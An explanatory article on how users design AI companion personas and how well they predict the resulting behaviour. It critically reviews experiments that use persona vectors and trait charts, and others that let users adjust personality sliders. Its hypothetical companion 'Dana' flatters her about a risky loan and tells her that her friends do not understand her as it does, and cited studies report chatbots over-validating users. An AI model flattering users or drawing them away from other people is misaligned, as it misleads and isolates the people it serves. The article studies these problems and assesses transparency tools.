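# How well people can predict the AI companions they design

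## How people build an AI companion and what they try to predict

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing personal relationship, for instance as a friend, partner or confidant. Most current companions run on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. Replika, available since 2017, is solely a companion app. On Character.AI, people create characters that they and strangers can talk to. Other people turn a general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT into a companion by describing the character it should play.

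In all three cases the user does part of the design. The user writes or picks a persona, which describes the chatbot's character, including its traits, manner, history and relation to the user. The user also adjusts settings and decides what the chatbot should remember. Each choice involves a guess about how the chatbot will behave. Someone who types "patient, a bit sarcastic, always honest with me" has some idea of how the companion will answer on a bad evening.

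Counts of the people who build AI companions are rough. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, put the number of user-created characters on Character.AI at over 18 million in October 2023. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, crawled the site between July 2024 and January 2025 and collected about 3.0 million character pages and 1.27 million user profiles. They started from creators on the homepage, followed the links between users, and took at most five characters from each, so their total is a minimum and their sample over-represents well-connected accounts. The median user in the sample had made two characters. Many of the characters are not strictly companions. By a conservative count, roughly one in four belongs to a known fictional or celebrity fandom.

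Published user counts for Replika differ by a factor of about twenty. Fortune (2024) reported 2 million users in June of that year, 500,000 of them paying. Replika now claims more than 42 million users worldwide. The larger number probably includes everyone who ever signed up, though the company does not say so.

### What a user can set

Replika's controls resemble those of a video game. A new user picks an avatar during setup and can later change details such as hair and eye colour, but only subscribers can choose a new avatar. *Replika*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists friend, sibling, mentor and romantic partner among the roles on offer, with voice calls reserved for the paid version. Users shape part of the companion's personality by buying traits with in-app coins or gems, according to Replika's *How do Traits and Interests work*. The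 Sassy trait makes replies sassier, and a purchased interest adds knowledge of a subject such as gardening or physics.

Users write the rest of a Replika's personality as a backstory. Replika advises them to write it in the third person with the companion's name ("Catrina loves hiking"), to repeat the traits that matter, and to avoid negatives, since the system handles "Catrina is friendly" better than "Catrina is not unfriendly". According to Replika, users can add or delete some of the companion's memories in a tab, while others belong to a deeper system that draws on patterns across the whole conversation history. The company recommends leaving memory to run automatically. It rebuilt the product, including memory, in 2026, so some of this advice may describe the older version.

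Creators on Character.AI shape a character mainly by writing text. They can write a greeting (the character's opening message), a short tagline, a description of up to 500 characters and a "definition" of up to 32,000. The definition can include a few example exchanges for the model to imitate, which Techopedia describes as a way to teach the chatbot to respond in a desired manner. A creator who writes only a greeting leaves nearly the whole character to the model. Lee and Joseph found a long description on 33% of the AI characters and a definition on 4%, although a crawler can count only what a page displays.

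Character.AI has added memory controls in steps. *Character.AI Enhances User Experience with Chat Memories Feature* (Wang, 2025) reported in May 2025 that all users could now type in key information for a character to keep. Blockchain.News described a later update that lets users pin messages and automatically collects "Facts" about the characters, which users can edit. The same update added two "chat styles", PipSqueak 2 and DeepSqueak, which are in effect different models. A Robo Rhythms blog post, *Character AI Lorebook and PipSqueak 2 Update*, dates the release to April 14, 2026.

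OpenAI lists a default personality for ChatGPT and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. In OpenAI's sample replies to someone who worries because a friend read a message an hour ago and has not replied, the Efficient version answers, "You are assuming intent from silence." The Friendly version begins with "Probably" and adds that this is no moral failing. Users can also set warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists to more, less or default. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates these controls to December 2025. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that they work alongside the user's custom instructions (free text about how to respond) and saved memories.

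Consumer products less often let users choose the model or its temperature, the setting for randomness. The Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT controls just described include no temperature setting. Some story apps offer more control. AI Dungeon lets players pick a model and version, and gives paying members advanced settings for its output (*How do I change the AI model I'm using*). Storychat sells a "Memory Dial" that increases how much of the past chat the character can draw on, from 8K on the free plan up to 1M. People who build a companion on a developer's interface usually get the most control, because they write the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* describes the system prompt as the place to define tone, level of detail and style.

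### What produces a reply

A reply depends on seven things, of which the persona is only one.

A companion starts with a trained model, whose developer selected the training text and then adjusted the model on examples of good answers and often on human ratings. This training gives the model a default behaviour, which is how it acts when nobody assigns it a persona. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual default as a friendly, helpful assistant, and traces a chatbot's character to a sequence of decisions that starts with the choice of training data. Users can sometimes choose between models, but they have no part in the training decisions, except as some of the many people whose ratings the company may collect.

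The next layer is the platform, which includes everything the company adds around the user's design, such as hidden instructions, filters, memory rules and the choice of model. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023), an early account from a companion company, explains that Chai users built a character from a name, an image and keywords such as "bubbly". Before release, the company fed thousands of logged conversations to each new persona, ran a safety classifier over the replies, and discarded personas that looked unsafe. It also kept retraining the underlying model on recent user conversations. The platform went through three major updates between its launch in May 2022 and March 2023, so a character created in the first month could be running on a different model by the following spring, even if its keywords hadn't changed.

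Replika's platform also makes choices during ordinary use. Replika warns that between levels 10 and 30 (levels rise as the user chats), the companion may try out topics and ways of interacting to discover what interests the user. Replika also says that its "Advanced AI" helps power conversations "only when needed", so the software decides when to use it. When a companion feels different after an update, Replika attributes this to new conversation data and suggests chatting and reacting more until the old manner returns. Such changes are hard to diagnose from the outside. 404 Media quoted a Character.AI user who was sure that "something is definitely up" with the bots, because the user's own style and effort had stayed the same. That is reasonable evidence that something other than the user's writing had changed, but it doesn't show what.

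The third element is the persona. On most platforms, the company's software puts the user's text, or text generated from the user's settings, in the system prompt alongside its own instructions. If the two conflict, the model's training and the company's rules determine which the model follows, and the user may never learn that there was a conflict. OpenAI discloses one such limit, which is that choosing a personality doesn't change ChatGPT's abilities or safety rules.

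A memory system selects facts from earlier conversations and inserts them into the text that the model reads. The Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* distinguishes the character a system displays (personality) from its adaptation to data about a particular user (personalization). Memory can cause personalization to interfere with personality. For example, a user might select a playful style in ChatGPT while an old saved memory records a preference for serious, professional answers. OpenAI says that the memory may then override or mute the chosen style. Users also can't be sure what the memory holds, because OpenAI says that since April 2025 ChatGPT has compiled memories from past chats in the background, in addition to the list of saved items.

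The fifth and sixth elements are the conversation so far and the user's latest message. The conversation includes both the user's earlier messages and the chatbot's replies. Because those replies return to the model as input, a chatbot that starts to gush or sound gloomy early on can become more so as the conversation continues. Over a long exchange, this is one cause of persona drift, a gradual departure from the assigned character.

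The last element is chance. At each step the model gives every possible next fragment a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one fragment at random. If fragment i has score s(i) and the temperature is T, its probability is

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all the candidates j. Take two candidates with scores 2 and 1. At T = 1 the first wins 73% of the time. At T = 0.5 it wins 88% of the time, and at T = 2 only 62%. A reply contains hundreds of such draws, and each one changes the text on which the next depends. The same companion can therefore answer the same message differently on Tuesday, with no change in anything the user or the company has set. A forecast about a companion is best read as a forecast about its usual behaviour, and one conversation is a poor test of it.

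The user writes only two of the seven parts, the persona and the latest message. The user, the model and the platform together produce the memory and the conversation so far. The company chooses the model and the platform layer, though it may offer users a menu of options, and it usually sets the temperature too. People who build their own system can make many of these decisions themselves, including the rules for memory and the timers that let a companion send a message unprompted, but they still start with a model that has already been trained.

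### Three ways a companion can depart from its design

Three terms describe what goes wrong. *Prediction error* is the gap between the chatbot behaviour a user forecast and the behaviour later measured. If a user expects warmth of 6 on a seven-point scale and raters score the conversations at 4, the error is two points. An *unmet intention* is behaviour the user asked for but did not get, and *unrequested behaviour* is anything the chatbot did that the user had not asked for.

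A prediction error is a mismatch between a companion's behaviour and what the user expected, whereas unmet intentions and unrequested behaviour are mismatches with what the user asked for. A user who asks for bluntness, but correctly expects from experience that the chatbot will soften its answers, has an unmet intention but no prediction error. A forum complaint can document that a companion ignored an instruction, but establishing a prediction error requires a forecast the user stated beforehand and a measurement of the behaviour on a comparable scale.

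Suppose a user, Dana, tells her companion to "be supportive and never judge me". She wants a kind friend who would still speak up if she were about to do something foolish. Before they talk, she predicts that its readiness to raise concerns will be 5 out of 7. She then tells it that she plans to lend her savings to a former partner who has never repaid a loan, and the companion praises her generosity. After reading a series of such conversations, raters score its readiness to raise concerns at 2. Dana's prediction error is three points, although the companion arguably did what she wrote. "Never judge me" can mean "do not look down on me" or "do not assess my plans". She meant the first, but a model that tends to please users by default will easily act on the second.

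A few weeks later Dana admits that she has skipped work again, and the companion tells her to take more responsibility. She now has an unmet intention, because she asked the companion not to judge her and it did. Several of the seven elements could be the cause. Her instruction contains a negative, which Replika warns can lead to confusing or contradictory behaviour. An old memory might record that she once wanted strict coaching. If she had mentioned heavy drinking, one of the platform's safety rules might have produced a stock warning that she took as a reproach. Rewriting the instruction as "Catrina accepts people as they are" would remove the negative, but it would also change the request, since accepting people is not quite the same as not judging them.

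Then the companion starts telling Dana that her friends do not understand her the way it does. This is unrequested behaviour, because nothing in her instruction asked for it. It could come from the model's habits, from romance stories in its training text, from a platform that experiments with ways of interacting, or from an unlucky random choice of words that later replies built on. Unrequested behaviour can be welcome, and Dana may be touched. A reply can also belong to more than one category. Dana had neither asked for the praise for her loan nor predicted it. If she had known that chatbots flatter and predicted the praise, it would only have been unrequested.

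### Why liking a companion is different from predicting it

Dana might give this companion five stars, but a high rating doesn't show that she accurately predicted what it would do. Ratings measure how she feels about what she got, and they can rise because the chatbot departed from her forecast. Research reviewed by Ghosh and colleagues suggests the same. In 2026 work by Cheng and colleagues, chatbots validated users almost 50% more than other people judging the same situation did, and users trusted the over-agreeable versions more and rated them higher. In work by Sharma and colleagues, also cited in the review, users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked pushing them towards distorted beliefs or actions against their own values. As the review reports them, neither finding concerns people forecasting a companion they designed, so neither gives a rate of prediction error.

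Ordinary use also hides prediction errors. Replika tells users who dislike a remark to change the subject, and someone who does this skilfully will have pleasant conversations whether or not they predicted the remark. Dana never sees the companion she thought she was building, so unless she wrote down her prediction of 5 out of 7 beforehand, she has little to compare with the one she got. A user can also correctly predict that a companion will forget names and still be annoyed each time it does.

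## An experiment on how well people predict the chatbot they designed

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, collected the kind of forecast that Dana never wrote down. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab, asked 80 people to write a system prompt for an emotional-support companion and forecast its traits before the first message. They then compared the forecasts with scores computed from the model's internal state. People who forecast more of a trait generally had prompts that scored higher on it, but the average forecast was too high or too low for 11 of the 15 traits they could analyse. A later version with the same title (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Intelligent User Interfaces, and its abstract gives the same sample size and count of traits.

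The participants were United States residents aged 20 to 69, recruited through Prolific, a site for online studies. Each picked an avatar and wrote a prompt of at least 100 characters, in proper sentences, for a companion that could "provide emotional support through difficult times". They then rated how they expected the companion to behave, using eight scales from 0 to 10 between opposite traits. One scale ran from sycophantic (0) to honest (10), with sycophancy meaning agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The others covered empathy, sociability, encouragement, toxicity, hallucination (presenting false statements as fact), humour and formality.

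After the forecast, 42 of the 80 participants saw a sunburst chart of the traits that the researchers' software predicted from their prompts. Longer wedges represented stronger traits, with desirable traits in green, harmful ones in red and neutral ones in grey. The other 38 saw only a list of trait definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their companion, which ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They could rewrite the prompt at any point, though this erased the chat. In a final questionnaire, participants reported how far they trusted the model, how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviour, and whether they had created the character they wanted.

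Participants forecast the traits only once, before anyone saw a chart. This first experiment therefore tested only unaided forecasts, not whether the chart makes forecasts more accurate.

### How a persona vector is made

A language model converts each fragment of text (a token) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait such as empathy. If the activations differ consistently between kind replies and cold ones, that difference gives the direction for empathy.

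Karny and colleagues adapted this method from 2025 work by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. For empathy, the steps were as follows.

1. Claude Haiku 3.5, a model made by Anthropic, wrote five pairs of contrasting system prompts. One prompt in a pair asked for compassion and genuine care. Its opposite asked for detachment, with a focus on facts and no regard for the person's emotional state.
2. The same model wrote 40 questions about situations likely to bring out the trait, for instance how to support a close friend who has just lost a job.
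3. Llama answered all 40 questions under all ten prompts, which produced 400 replies, and the software saved the activations for each.
4. GPT-4.1-mini, a model from OpenAI, rated how empathetic each reply was from 0 to 100. The researchers kept replies to the empathetic prompts only if they scored above 50, and replies to the cold prompts only if they scored below 50.
5. They averaged the activations across all the tokens in each reply, and then across all the replies in each group.
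6. They subtracted the cold average from the empathetic one. The result was the persona vector.

The fourth step removes replies in which Llama did not follow its instructions. Without it, a reply with little empathy would count as an example of empathy because the prompt asked for it. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes nearly the same procedure for altruism in another small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, with the same rating model and the same cut-off at 50.

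There is reasonable evidence that directions of this kind are related to behaviour. The experiments in *PERSONA* (2026) added trait vectors to a model's activations while it wrote its replies, and the rated trait grew stronger as the amount added increased. Traits that conflict with safety training, such as self-interest, were much harder to produce. But the forecasting study depends on using a direction to calculate a number from a system prompt, which is a different operation from adding a vector to the activations.

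### From the vector to a persona score

A persona score measures how far a system prompt's activations point along the persona vector. The formula is

s = (a·b) / ||b||,

where a stands for the activations at the last token of the system prompt and b for the persona vector. The product a·b comes from multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results, and ||b|| is the length of b.

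Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let a = (3, 4) and b = (6, 8), which point in the same direction. Then a·b = 3×6 + 4×8 = 50 and ||b|| = √(36 + 64) = 10, so the score is s = 50/10 = 5. If a kept its length but lay at a right angle to b, as (4, −3) does, the score would be 0. If a were (−3, −4), the score would be −5, and the researchers would read the prompt as unempathetic.

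Raw scores had very different ranges for different traits. To put them on a common scale, the researchers had Haiku write 50 more prompts for each trait, each one to five sentences long, that expressed the trait or its opposite as strongly as possible. They then divided every positive score by the highest score these prompts reached, and every negative score by the absolute value of the lowest. If the highest score for empathy were 10, the invented score of 5 would become 0.5, and the chart would show a half-length wedge for "empathetic" and nothing for "unempathetic".

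To check the scores, the researchers had Haiku write 25 prompts per trait, five at each of five strengths, and measured how closely the score followed the strength. They report this as R², the share of the variation in scores that the requested strength accounts for. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 0.34 for hallucination. Karny and colleagues suggest that hallucination is hard to produce on demand, and that Llama's refusals left fewer usable examples of the safety-related traits. They also used these prompts to choose which of the model's layers to read, so the R² values are probably a little too high.

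Two thirds of the variation in the hallucination score came from something other than the level of hallucination specified in the prompt. The finding that participants expected too much truthfulness depends on this vector, so it is the least certain of the eleven.

### Getting the direction right and the strength wrong

Forecasts and scores correlated positively for all fifteen traits. For empathy the correlation was 0.68, so the forecasts accounted for about 47% of the variation in the scores. Participants who wrote warmer prompts than others usually expected warmer companions, and those companions scored as warmer.

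Forecasts of a trait can correlate well with its measured strength and still be far too high or too low. For example, if three people forecast empathy at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and their prompts score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the forecasts rank the companions perfectly and the correlation is 1, but all three are too high. Their calibration, the agreement between the predicted and measured strength of a trait, is poor.

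Karny and colleagues tested calibration by comparing the average forecast for each trait with the average score. They report each gap as Cohen's d, the mean difference between forecast and score divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A positive value means people overestimated the trait on average.

| Pair of traits | First trait | Opposite trait |
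|---|---|---|
| Empathetic / unempathetic | too high (0.74) | no clear difference (0.01) |
| Encouraging / discouraging | too high (1.19) | no clear difference (−0.17) |
| Honest / sycophantic | too high (1.06) | too low (−0.42) |
| Truthful / hallucinatory | too high (0.98) | no clear difference (0.18) |
| Funny / serious | too high (1.04) | too low (−1.82) |
| Casual / formal | too high (1.06) | too low (−0.35) |
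| Respectful / toxic | too low (−0.29) | not analysed |
| Social / antisocial | no clear difference (0.03) | too high (0.23) |

The researchers left out "toxic" because no participant's prompt scored as toxic at all. The figure for "respectful" is a correction. The paper prints −0.169, but its test statistic (t = −2.615 with 80 people) implies −0.29. The printed value looks like a copying error, because the paper gives the same value for "discouraging".

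The count of 11 out of 15 is less informative than it seems. Each participant gave one rating per pair, which the researchers split into two numbers, so anyone who rated a companion too close to "honest" automatically rated it too far from "sycophantic". Three of the eight pairs contribute two errors each to the 11. The average forecast was off on at least one side of all eight pairs, which is a higher proportion but comes from eight ratings per person.

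The lack of a clear difference on four traits doesn't show that people forecast them well, either. The test compares averages, so if half the participants guessed far too high on sociability and the other half far too low, the errors would cancel out. For "unempathetic" and "discouraging", most forecasts and most scores were probably close to zero, since few people would design a cold companion for someone in distress, so the two could agree even if people had no skill at forecasting.

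### The score is itself a forecast

Karny and colleagues call the persona score the "actual" activation of a trait, which is accurate in a narrow sense. But the software calculates the score from the system prompt, before the companion has written anything, so the experiment compared a person's forecast with a computer's forecast. It did not measure the companion's behaviour, so the gaps between the two forecasts are not prediction errors in the strict sense.

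The check on the scores showed that a prompt written to request a lot of empathy gets a higher score than one written to request a little. This is evidence that the score tracks what a prompt asks for. It doesn't show whether Llama then does what the prompt asks, and a small model may well not.

Comments from two of the 80 participants hint at how the companions behaved. One person who saw the chart had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, noticed that the chart gave them little weight, and reported that "the bot presented false information". The score seems to have been a better guide to that companion's behavior than the instruction was. Another person, who didn't see the chart, complained that the companion hadn't followed the prompt as closely as they would have liked.

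A better test would not be difficult, because the study's software saved every conversation in full. Raters who knew neither the forecast nor the score could read the chats and judge how empathetic, honest or sycophantic the companion had been. Researchers could then check whether the forecasts or the scores came closer to those ratings. If the scores were clearly closer, there would be much stronger evidence that people misjudge their companions.

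### How the choice of scale affects the errors

Even if the scores track behaviour, both the size and the direction of the reported errors would depend on how the researchers set the scale.

The three imaginary people, who forecast 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, might have companions with raw scores of 6, 4 and 2. If the most extreme prompt that Haiku wrote scores 10, the rescaled scores are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and everyone has overestimated. If it scores 6.7, the rescaled scores are about 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and everyone is right. If it scores 5, the first score is capped at 1, the others become 0.8 and 0.4, and everyone has underestimated. The companions stay in the same order in all three cases. Only the top of the scale changes, and its position depends on how extreme a prompt Haiku happened to write.

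This is a serious problem for the claims about strength. A participant who rates a companion 9 out of 10 for empathy presumably means that it will be very empathetic by ordinary standards. A score of 1, however, means that the prompt matches the most empathetic one in a set designed to be as extreme as possible. A participant could therefore be right by ordinary standards and still appear to overestimate the companion's empathy when the rating is compared with the score.

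Karny and colleagues also noticed that shorter prompts produced more extreme scores than longer ones with equivalent content. The top of the scale may therefore have come from a prompt of a sentence or two. If so, a participant who described the same character in five careful sentences would get a lower score and look too optimistic. The researchers suspect that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but that explanation fits poorly with a score taken from the last token alone. Scores also became unreliable when prompts lacked complete, properly punctuated sentences, so the researchers required participants to write in such sentences, which people who design companions at home don't have to do.

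The scale's zero point is also uncertain, because the formula doesn't guarantee that a neutral prompt scores zero. Suppose the average activations were (10, 10) for empathetic replies and (4, 2) for cold ones. The difference is (6, 8), the same vector as before. The formula gives the empathetic average a score of 14 and the cold average a score of 4. Both are positive, so the chart would label even the cold average as empathetic. The real scores can't have been this lopsided for every trait, since the researchers divided negative scores by a negative extreme. But a smaller shift could still make a slightly funny prompt score as slightly serious, and the largest error in the study is that people underestimated seriousness.

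These objections apply much less to the correlations. Changing the top of the scale doesn't affect the order of the prompts, apart from ties at the ceiling, and moving the zero point mostly doesn't either. The experiment best supports its less publicised finding, that people can tell roughly which prompts will score higher on a trait.

### The evidence for optimism

Karny and colleagues conclude that participants had a "pronounced optimism bias", overestimating desirable traits and underestimating undesirable ones. The results support only the first claim, as participants overestimated four of the six desirable traits (empathy, encouragement, honesty and truthfulness).

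The other half of the claim rests on sycophancy, the only one of the five undesirable traits the study could analyse that participants underestimated. There was no clear difference for lack of empathy, discouragement or hallucination. Participants expected their companions to be more antisocial and less respectful than the scores indicated, and both results go against the claim. These two exceptions are small (0.23 and 0.29), but the sycophancy result, at 0.42, isn't large either.

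Participants also expected too much humour and informality, which the researchers class as neutral. A simpler explanation than optimism is that people predicted high levels of any trait they had asked for, good or neutral, and that the extreme prompts at the top of the scale made these predictions look too high. This would account for most of the overestimates, but not the result for respectfulness.

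The sycophancy result deserves attention because it concerns the mistake Dana made when she asked for support and got praise for a bad loan. It would also fit with a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues, which the study cites, that training models to be warm made them more sycophantic. Still, it is one moderate effect on one small model, from a vector with an R² just over 0.5.

### What the chart changed

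After the chat, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the model at 5.60 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.13 for those who had not (p = .042). Those who had seen the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their desire to see it again at 6.05.

The two groups were similar on every other measure. They wrote about the same number of prompts (1.64 with the chart and 1.58 without) and sent about the same number of messages, and their final prompts scored similarly on every trait. Those who saw the chart felt no more able to predict unintended behaviour. Both groups were also about equally satisfied with their final character (6.21 and 5.97), regardless of the errors in their forecasts.

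The result on trust (p = .042) is weak evidence that the chart made a difference. It is the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons with a p-value below .05. Three of the ten checked that the groups were alike at the start, so the chart could have affected only the other seven. If it had no effect and the seven tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be about 30%. The tests overlap, so this figure is only a rough guide.

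The group with the chart already reported somewhat more trust before seeing it, though this difference could be due to chance (p = .193). If the chart raised trust, that group's trust should have increased more, but the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437). Karny and colleagues acknowledge that trust developed similarly in both groups, yet conclude that the chart significantly increased it.

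The study's failure to find other effects is also weak evidence that there were none. With 42 people in one group and 38 in the other, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. If the chart had led a few people to fix a flattering companion, the study would not have detected it.

### A follow-up with a chart that updates

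The same researchers have since run a larger experiment that, unlike the first, tests whether a chart improves people's judgements. For *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) recruited 246 people and used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They rejected Llama-3.2-3B, the model from the first experiment, because its inconsistent conversation made it hard to analyse behaviour reliably, which raises doubts about the earlier study.

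Participants in the follow-up read one of two prepared prompts instead of designing a chatbot. One prompt was for a helpful assistant and the other for a bold character willing to role-play. They predicted how strongly the chatbot would show six traits, chatted with it for ten minutes, and rated the traits again. All of them later repeated this with the other prompt, and this time some saw a fixed chart, some saw a chart that updated after every message, and some saw no chart. The new scores tracked the trait strength requested in test prompts much better than the old scores did, with an R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits.

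Before chatting, participants without a chart had a typical error of 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-play character, on a scale from −1 to 1. After ten minutes of conversation, their error was no smaller, at 0.64 and 0.69 when measured against the average score over the whole chat. A chart of either kind modestly reduced the error in these later ratings (d = 0.36), and the updating chart reduced it more than the fixed one (d = 0.32, p = .037). Participants without a chart became more confident in their ability to predict the model, although their predictions were no more accurate.

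People who talked to the chatbot had far more evidence about its conduct than people who had only read the prompt, yet their ratings did not move closer to the scores. Karny and colleagues take this to mean that people learn little about a model's dispositions from its replies. That may be true, but we would expect the same result if the scores measured something other than what the replies are like.

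One participant asked the role-play character for advice on making friends and breaking into audiobook narration, found it "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. But its empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. The researchers count the rating as a large error by the participant, who admitted to ignoring the chart. They argue that activations can reveal a disposition that isn't obvious from the text, such as a tendency to flatter the user.

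The argument is somewhat convincing for sycophancy, since flattery works best when the listener doesn't notice it, but less so for empathy. In both studies, the researchers' example of a cold prompt is an instruction to focus only on facts, so the empathy vector may partly measure whether a reply is practical or emotional. Advice on audiobook narration is practical. Another participant's score fell from slightly positive to −0.65 after a question about retirement savings, though this participant did find the model uncaring. A third, who asked about politics and savings, also got negative scores. This explanation is a guess, but researchers could test it by having people rate the replies without seeing the scores. The follow-up used human raters only to judge how strongly the test prompts expressed each trait.

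The benefit of the charts needs the same caution, because the people who gave ratings closer to the scores had seen a display of those scores. Karny and colleagues reply that participants couldn't simply copy the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation rather than a single turn. This is only partly convincing for the updating chart. A panel beneath it plotted a selected trait's score at every turn so far, so participants could estimate the average by eye. It is still unknown whether they also understood better how the chatbot had treated them.

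### The researchers' limitations and their case for such charts

Karny and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They note that GPT-4.1-mini may not judge traits as people would, and that subtracting averages is a cruder way to find a direction than training a classifier on the activations. Trouble with companions also usually emerges over weeks or months, they write, which a ten-minute chat can't reproduce. They add that their coarse rating scale may have exaggerated participants' errors. A rating from 0 to 10 across two opposites leaves only five steps on each side, so forecasts could move only in jumps of 0.2.

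The researchers suggest that the chart made so little difference because designing a supportive companion was too easy, since most reasonable prompts would give an acceptable result. People might also need several sessions to learn to use the chart, or a reminder to stop and think about it. In MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn concludes that "transparency alone is not enough".

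He wants such charts mainly because they could warn people about a companion's faults at the design stage, while the prompt is still easy to change. People now discover these faults by talking to the companion, when the faults may already have done some harm. He hopes that such displays will become as common as nutrition labels. The software can compute a score from the prompt alone, before the model has generated any reply. But it needs access to the model's activations, which users of ChatGPT or Character.AI don't have, so the company would have to provide the chart.

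Karny and colleagues note that this creates another risk. A company could display less sycophancy than its model's activations indicate, and users would have no way to check. If charts do raise trust, as the first experiment tentatively suggests, a false chart could leave people worse off than having no chart.

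## Experiments in which people adjust a chatbot's personality

People who build a companion set its personality with sliders, menus and text boxes. They rarely get a chart of its traits, so they learn what the controls do by using them. Four recent experiments let people use such controls, or varied the personality for them, and then measured how they felt about the chatbot or robot. None asked people for a prediction beforehand, so the experiments can't provide a rate of prediction error. They do show which settings people change after seeing how a companion behaves, and whether people rate a companion differently when they helped to make it.

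### Eight sliders and six exchanges

Earlier research tools fixed the persona before the chat began. CloChat, a prototype that Ha, Jeon and colleagues presented in 2024, let users specify a persona's background, interests, way of speaking and appearance. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues examined what people do when they can also change the personality during the conversation.

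The researchers, most of them at the University of Sydney, recruited 60 people through Prolific and gave them a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot had eight sliders, each from 1 to 5: decency, profoundness, vibrancy, engagement, serviceability (helpfulness), subservience (deference), instability (mood swings) and neuroticism (insecurity). The software put the slider values in the system prompt, which defined each slider position in words. Decency at 1 meant "Blunt, rude, mocking, sarcastic", and subservience at 5 meant that the chatbot always agreed.

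People can use sliders like these to separate wishes that they might combine in a single sentence. Dana, who told her companion to "be supportive and never judge me", could have set decency to 5 and subservience to 2. The prompt defined a subservience of 2 as cooperative but ready to push back on poor ideas.

Each participant had three conversations of six exchanges. One was about stress before a deadline (the informational task), one about a nightmare involving a giant talking sandwich (emotional), and one about leading a difficult team (appraisal, meaning help judging a situation). Participants set all eight sliders before each conversation and could move one slider after each reply.

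Jayasiriwardene and colleagues sorted the settings with latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar combinations of scores. In all three tasks, the most common final profile was high on helpfulness and decency. In the nightmare task, it was also high on engagement and profoundness. The researchers conclude that people's expectations moved towards closer roles, for instance from a "guide" to a "partner".

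This conclusion depends too much on the names of the profiles. The researchers grouped the starting and final settings separately, and ChatGPT suggested a name for each group based on its average settings. In the nightmare task, the most common starting profile was "Supportive Engager" and the most common final one was "Highly Capable Supportive Partner", but both are described as high in the same four traits. A participant could therefore have moved from the first profile to the second without changing any settings.

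The slider movements are more informative. In the nightmare task, 63% of participants moved sliders back and forth in response to the chatbot, whereas in the leadership task 48% kept their settings fairly steady. The paper gives contradictory accounts of the deadline task. In its results section, 63% of participants kept experimenting, but in its discussion section, most settled early and then made minor refinements. Across the tasks, people adjusted neuroticism, subservience and instability most, and engagement and decency least.

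A setting is a request, though Jayasiriwardene and colleagues treat it as an expectation. If someone lowers subservience after a fawning reply, the slider record doesn't show why. They may not have expected the fawning, which would be a prediction error, or they may have predicted it correctly and found that they didn't like it. They may also just be curious what the slider does, as the researchers acknowledge.

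### When a slider seems to do nothing

A quarter of the participants (15 of 60) reported that the sliders had little effect. One wrote that "a notch or two was not always perceptible", and another found it hard to imagine what all the sliders would do together. Participants generally gave positive ratings when asked how well the replies had matched their chosen traits. This is the closest the study came to measuring prediction, but participants gave these ratings after the conversation, when they had already seen the replies.

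Some of the complaints may have come from the system prompt, which participants could not see. The prompt required the chatbot to guide the user with questions and save its complete answer for the last of the six exchanges. This conflicted with two of the settings participants could choose, helpfulness at 5, defined as solving problems "quickly and completely", and engagement at 1, defined as detached, minimal replies. One participant found it "annoying how long it took to get the answer", and some noticed no difference when they lowered engagement. The hidden instructions would produce complaints like these, though they may not have caused these particular ones.

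Average trust rose from 3.57 out of 5 before the study to 3.85 after it, an increase of 0.58 standard deviations of the individual changes. This is weak evidence that the sliders increased trust, just as the forecasting study's trust result was weak evidence for its chart. Participants rated their trust in AI systems in general before the study and in this chatbot after it, and no comparison group used the chatbot without sliders. The trust questionnaire included statements on whether AI systems react unpredictably and whether it is hard to know what they will do next, but the researchers report only the overall average, not separate results for these statements.

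### How much personality people like

Everyone in the Sydney study chose their own settings, so it is hard to tell how much they would have liked the same personality if they hadn't chosen it. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) instead assigned each of 150 adults in the United States one of three GPT-4o assistants to help plan a day trip to New York. One assistant was low on all of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use to describe personality, one was medium and one was high. The traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability.

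Rahman and Desai controlled the levels with trait modulation keys, which are blocks of prompt text. Each trait has two keys at each level. One describes the character, mostly in adjectives, and the other gives directions for tone, word choice, sentence structure and punctuation. Five traits at three levels give 30 keys and 243 possible personalities.

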